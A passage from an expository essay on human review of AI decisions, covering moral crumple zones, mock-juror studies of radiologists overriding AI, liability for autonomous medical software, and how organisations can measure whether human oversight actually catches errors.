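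Human reviewers can also usefully handle appeals, because appealed decisions are more likely to be wrong than ordinary output. Suppose 100 of 10,000 marks are wrong, and half the students with wrong marks appeal, along with 5% of the others. A teacher then reviews 545 marks, of which 50 are wrong. With the sensitivity and specificity of the AI-supported mammography screening, she would correct about 40 wrong marks and wrongly change about seven correct ones. If she reviewed all 10,000, she would correct about 80 and wrongly change about 149. However, reviewing only appeals would miss most marks that are too high, because students rarely complain about them.

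These replies are good reasons to give people particular jobs, but much weaker reasons to require a person to approve every result.

### Elish and the moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest an automated system can take the blame for its failure and so protect the system and its makers, even when that person had little control. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

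The Uber crash in Tempe is a partial example. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been looking at her phone, but the company had removed the second operator and programmed the car to delay hard braking.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign fault when the AI cannot be held legally responsible. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the judgements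 that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

Suppose jurors assign 20% of the fault for a $100,000 injury to the victim, 40% to the company and 40% to the AI. Under a rule that deducts only the victim's own share, the victim can recover $80,000 if the AI's share all moves to the company, and $60,000 if half of it moves to the victim. The experiment supports Elish's idea that people with little control over a system can be blamed, but its users had prompted the AI themselves and were not professionals assigned to check it.

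Taking away a reviewer's choices can also make her feel less responsible. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with six, four, two or one of six possible actions available. People with only one available action made better decisions, because the software had removed the unsafe ones, but felt less responsible for a crash. Participants in every group could also reject all the available actions, but they rarely did, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. A reviewer whose only real option is to approve is in much the same position, and it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the result.

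### Jurors and the radiologist who disagreed

A radiologist who misses a brain bleed may face a lawsuit whether or not she used AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects the verdict by having more than 1,300 people judge hypothetical malpractice cases. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment, in which 282 people read about a bleed that the AI had found and the radiologist had dismissed.

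| What jurors read about the missed bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| No AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors knew how often its all-clears were wrong | 33% |
| The AI found it | Nearly 75% |
| *Second experiment: the AI found it* | |
| Radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result | 75% |
| Radiologist read it before and again after seeing the AI's result | 53% |

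Disagreeing with a correct AI therefore made the radiologist look worse. Suppose she orders more tests only when her expected loss from a lawsuit exceeds the trouble of ordering them. If her chance of losing a suit rises from 56% to 75%, the risk of a bleed at which she orders tests falls by a quarter, say from 2% to 1.5%. Some extra testing is sensible, because the AI's alarm is also evidence of a bleed. But the risk of a lawsuit gives her a reason to test even more, including when she has good reason to think the alarm is false. Patients bear most of the harm, in anxiety and needless tests. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, said that radiologists have reason not to disagree with AI because a wrong disagreement will count against them in court.

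An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. Its 2,000 American participants judged doctors who had accepted or rejected AI advice on treatment (Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*). They viewed doctors more favourably for accepting the advice, even when the treatment harmed the patient, according to Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*.

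It is less clear that doctors respond to this incentive. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists, of whom 21 were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI. But in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, the way radiologists changed their estimates was not consistent with fear of liability. Mock jurors also decide alone after reading a short description, whereas real jurors hear experts and argue with each other, and most malpractice cases settle before trial.

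The second experiment gives hospitals a legal reason to prefer human-first review, but machine-first review may be more accurate when the AI is stronger than the doctor. The experiment also does not show whether the radiologist's extra reading or independent judgement impressed jurors, because no group read about a radiologist who looked twice after seeing the AI's result.

As AI improves, courts may have to decide whether ignoring it is negligent in itself. Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that doctors should not have a duty to follow an AI system just because it is more accurate on average. They should have that duty only if their institution has endorsed the system and they have enough information to judge when it applies to a particular patient.

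### Liability without a reviewer

Some systems work without a human reviewer, as Vara's software does for the mammograms it clears. In the United States, the FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

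When no human reviews an AI system's output, responsibility has to fall on the developer, the deployer or both. The American Medical Association has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' failures and carry insurance. The developer of IDx-DR has said it accepts liability for the system's errors, and Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for its AI. A hospital could still be negligent if it used the software on the wrong patients or ignored signs that the software was getting worse.

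Suing a developer isn't necessarily easier for the patient. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a patient doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless but generally does have to show that the product was defective. If a program misses 3% of cancers, the rate its developer disclosed, one missed cancer does not prove a defect. A radiologist's miss is not always negligent either, so some patients would go without compensation whether they sued the developer or the radiologist.

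### Evidence that oversight works

An organisation has to measure whether review protects anyone, starting with the reviewer's *catch rate*, the share of machine errors that she corrects. It can estimate this rate by planting known errors in ordinary work. It also has to count the correct results she overturns, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

Override records give a quick upper limit on the share of errors a reviewer catches. Suppose an audit finds that a program makes about 100 errors in 10,000 results, and the reviewer changed only five results. Even if all five changes were right, she corrected only about 5% of the errors. A high override rate is much weaker evidence of how many errors a reviewer catches. The tutors who supervised LearnLM changed about a quarter of its messages, mostly for pacing and tone, which shows that they used their authority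 but not how many mistakes they caught.

A reviewer also needs enough time. If a proper check takes three minutes and she has 400 results to approve in an eight-hour day, she can check at most 160 of them. The other 240 go out unchecked, even if the hospital's policy requires human review. Managers can calculate this from the workload before they buy the software.

Authority is harder to assess, because an unused stop button may mean that the system works well or that people are afraid to press it. Better evidence would be cases in which someone overrode or stopped the system, the organisation acted on the decision, and the person was not penalised when the stop proved unnecessary. Routine rules can discourage overrides without forbidding them. If a doctor has to write a justification each time she rejects the AI's advice but can accept it with one click, she has a reason to accept it when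 she is busy.
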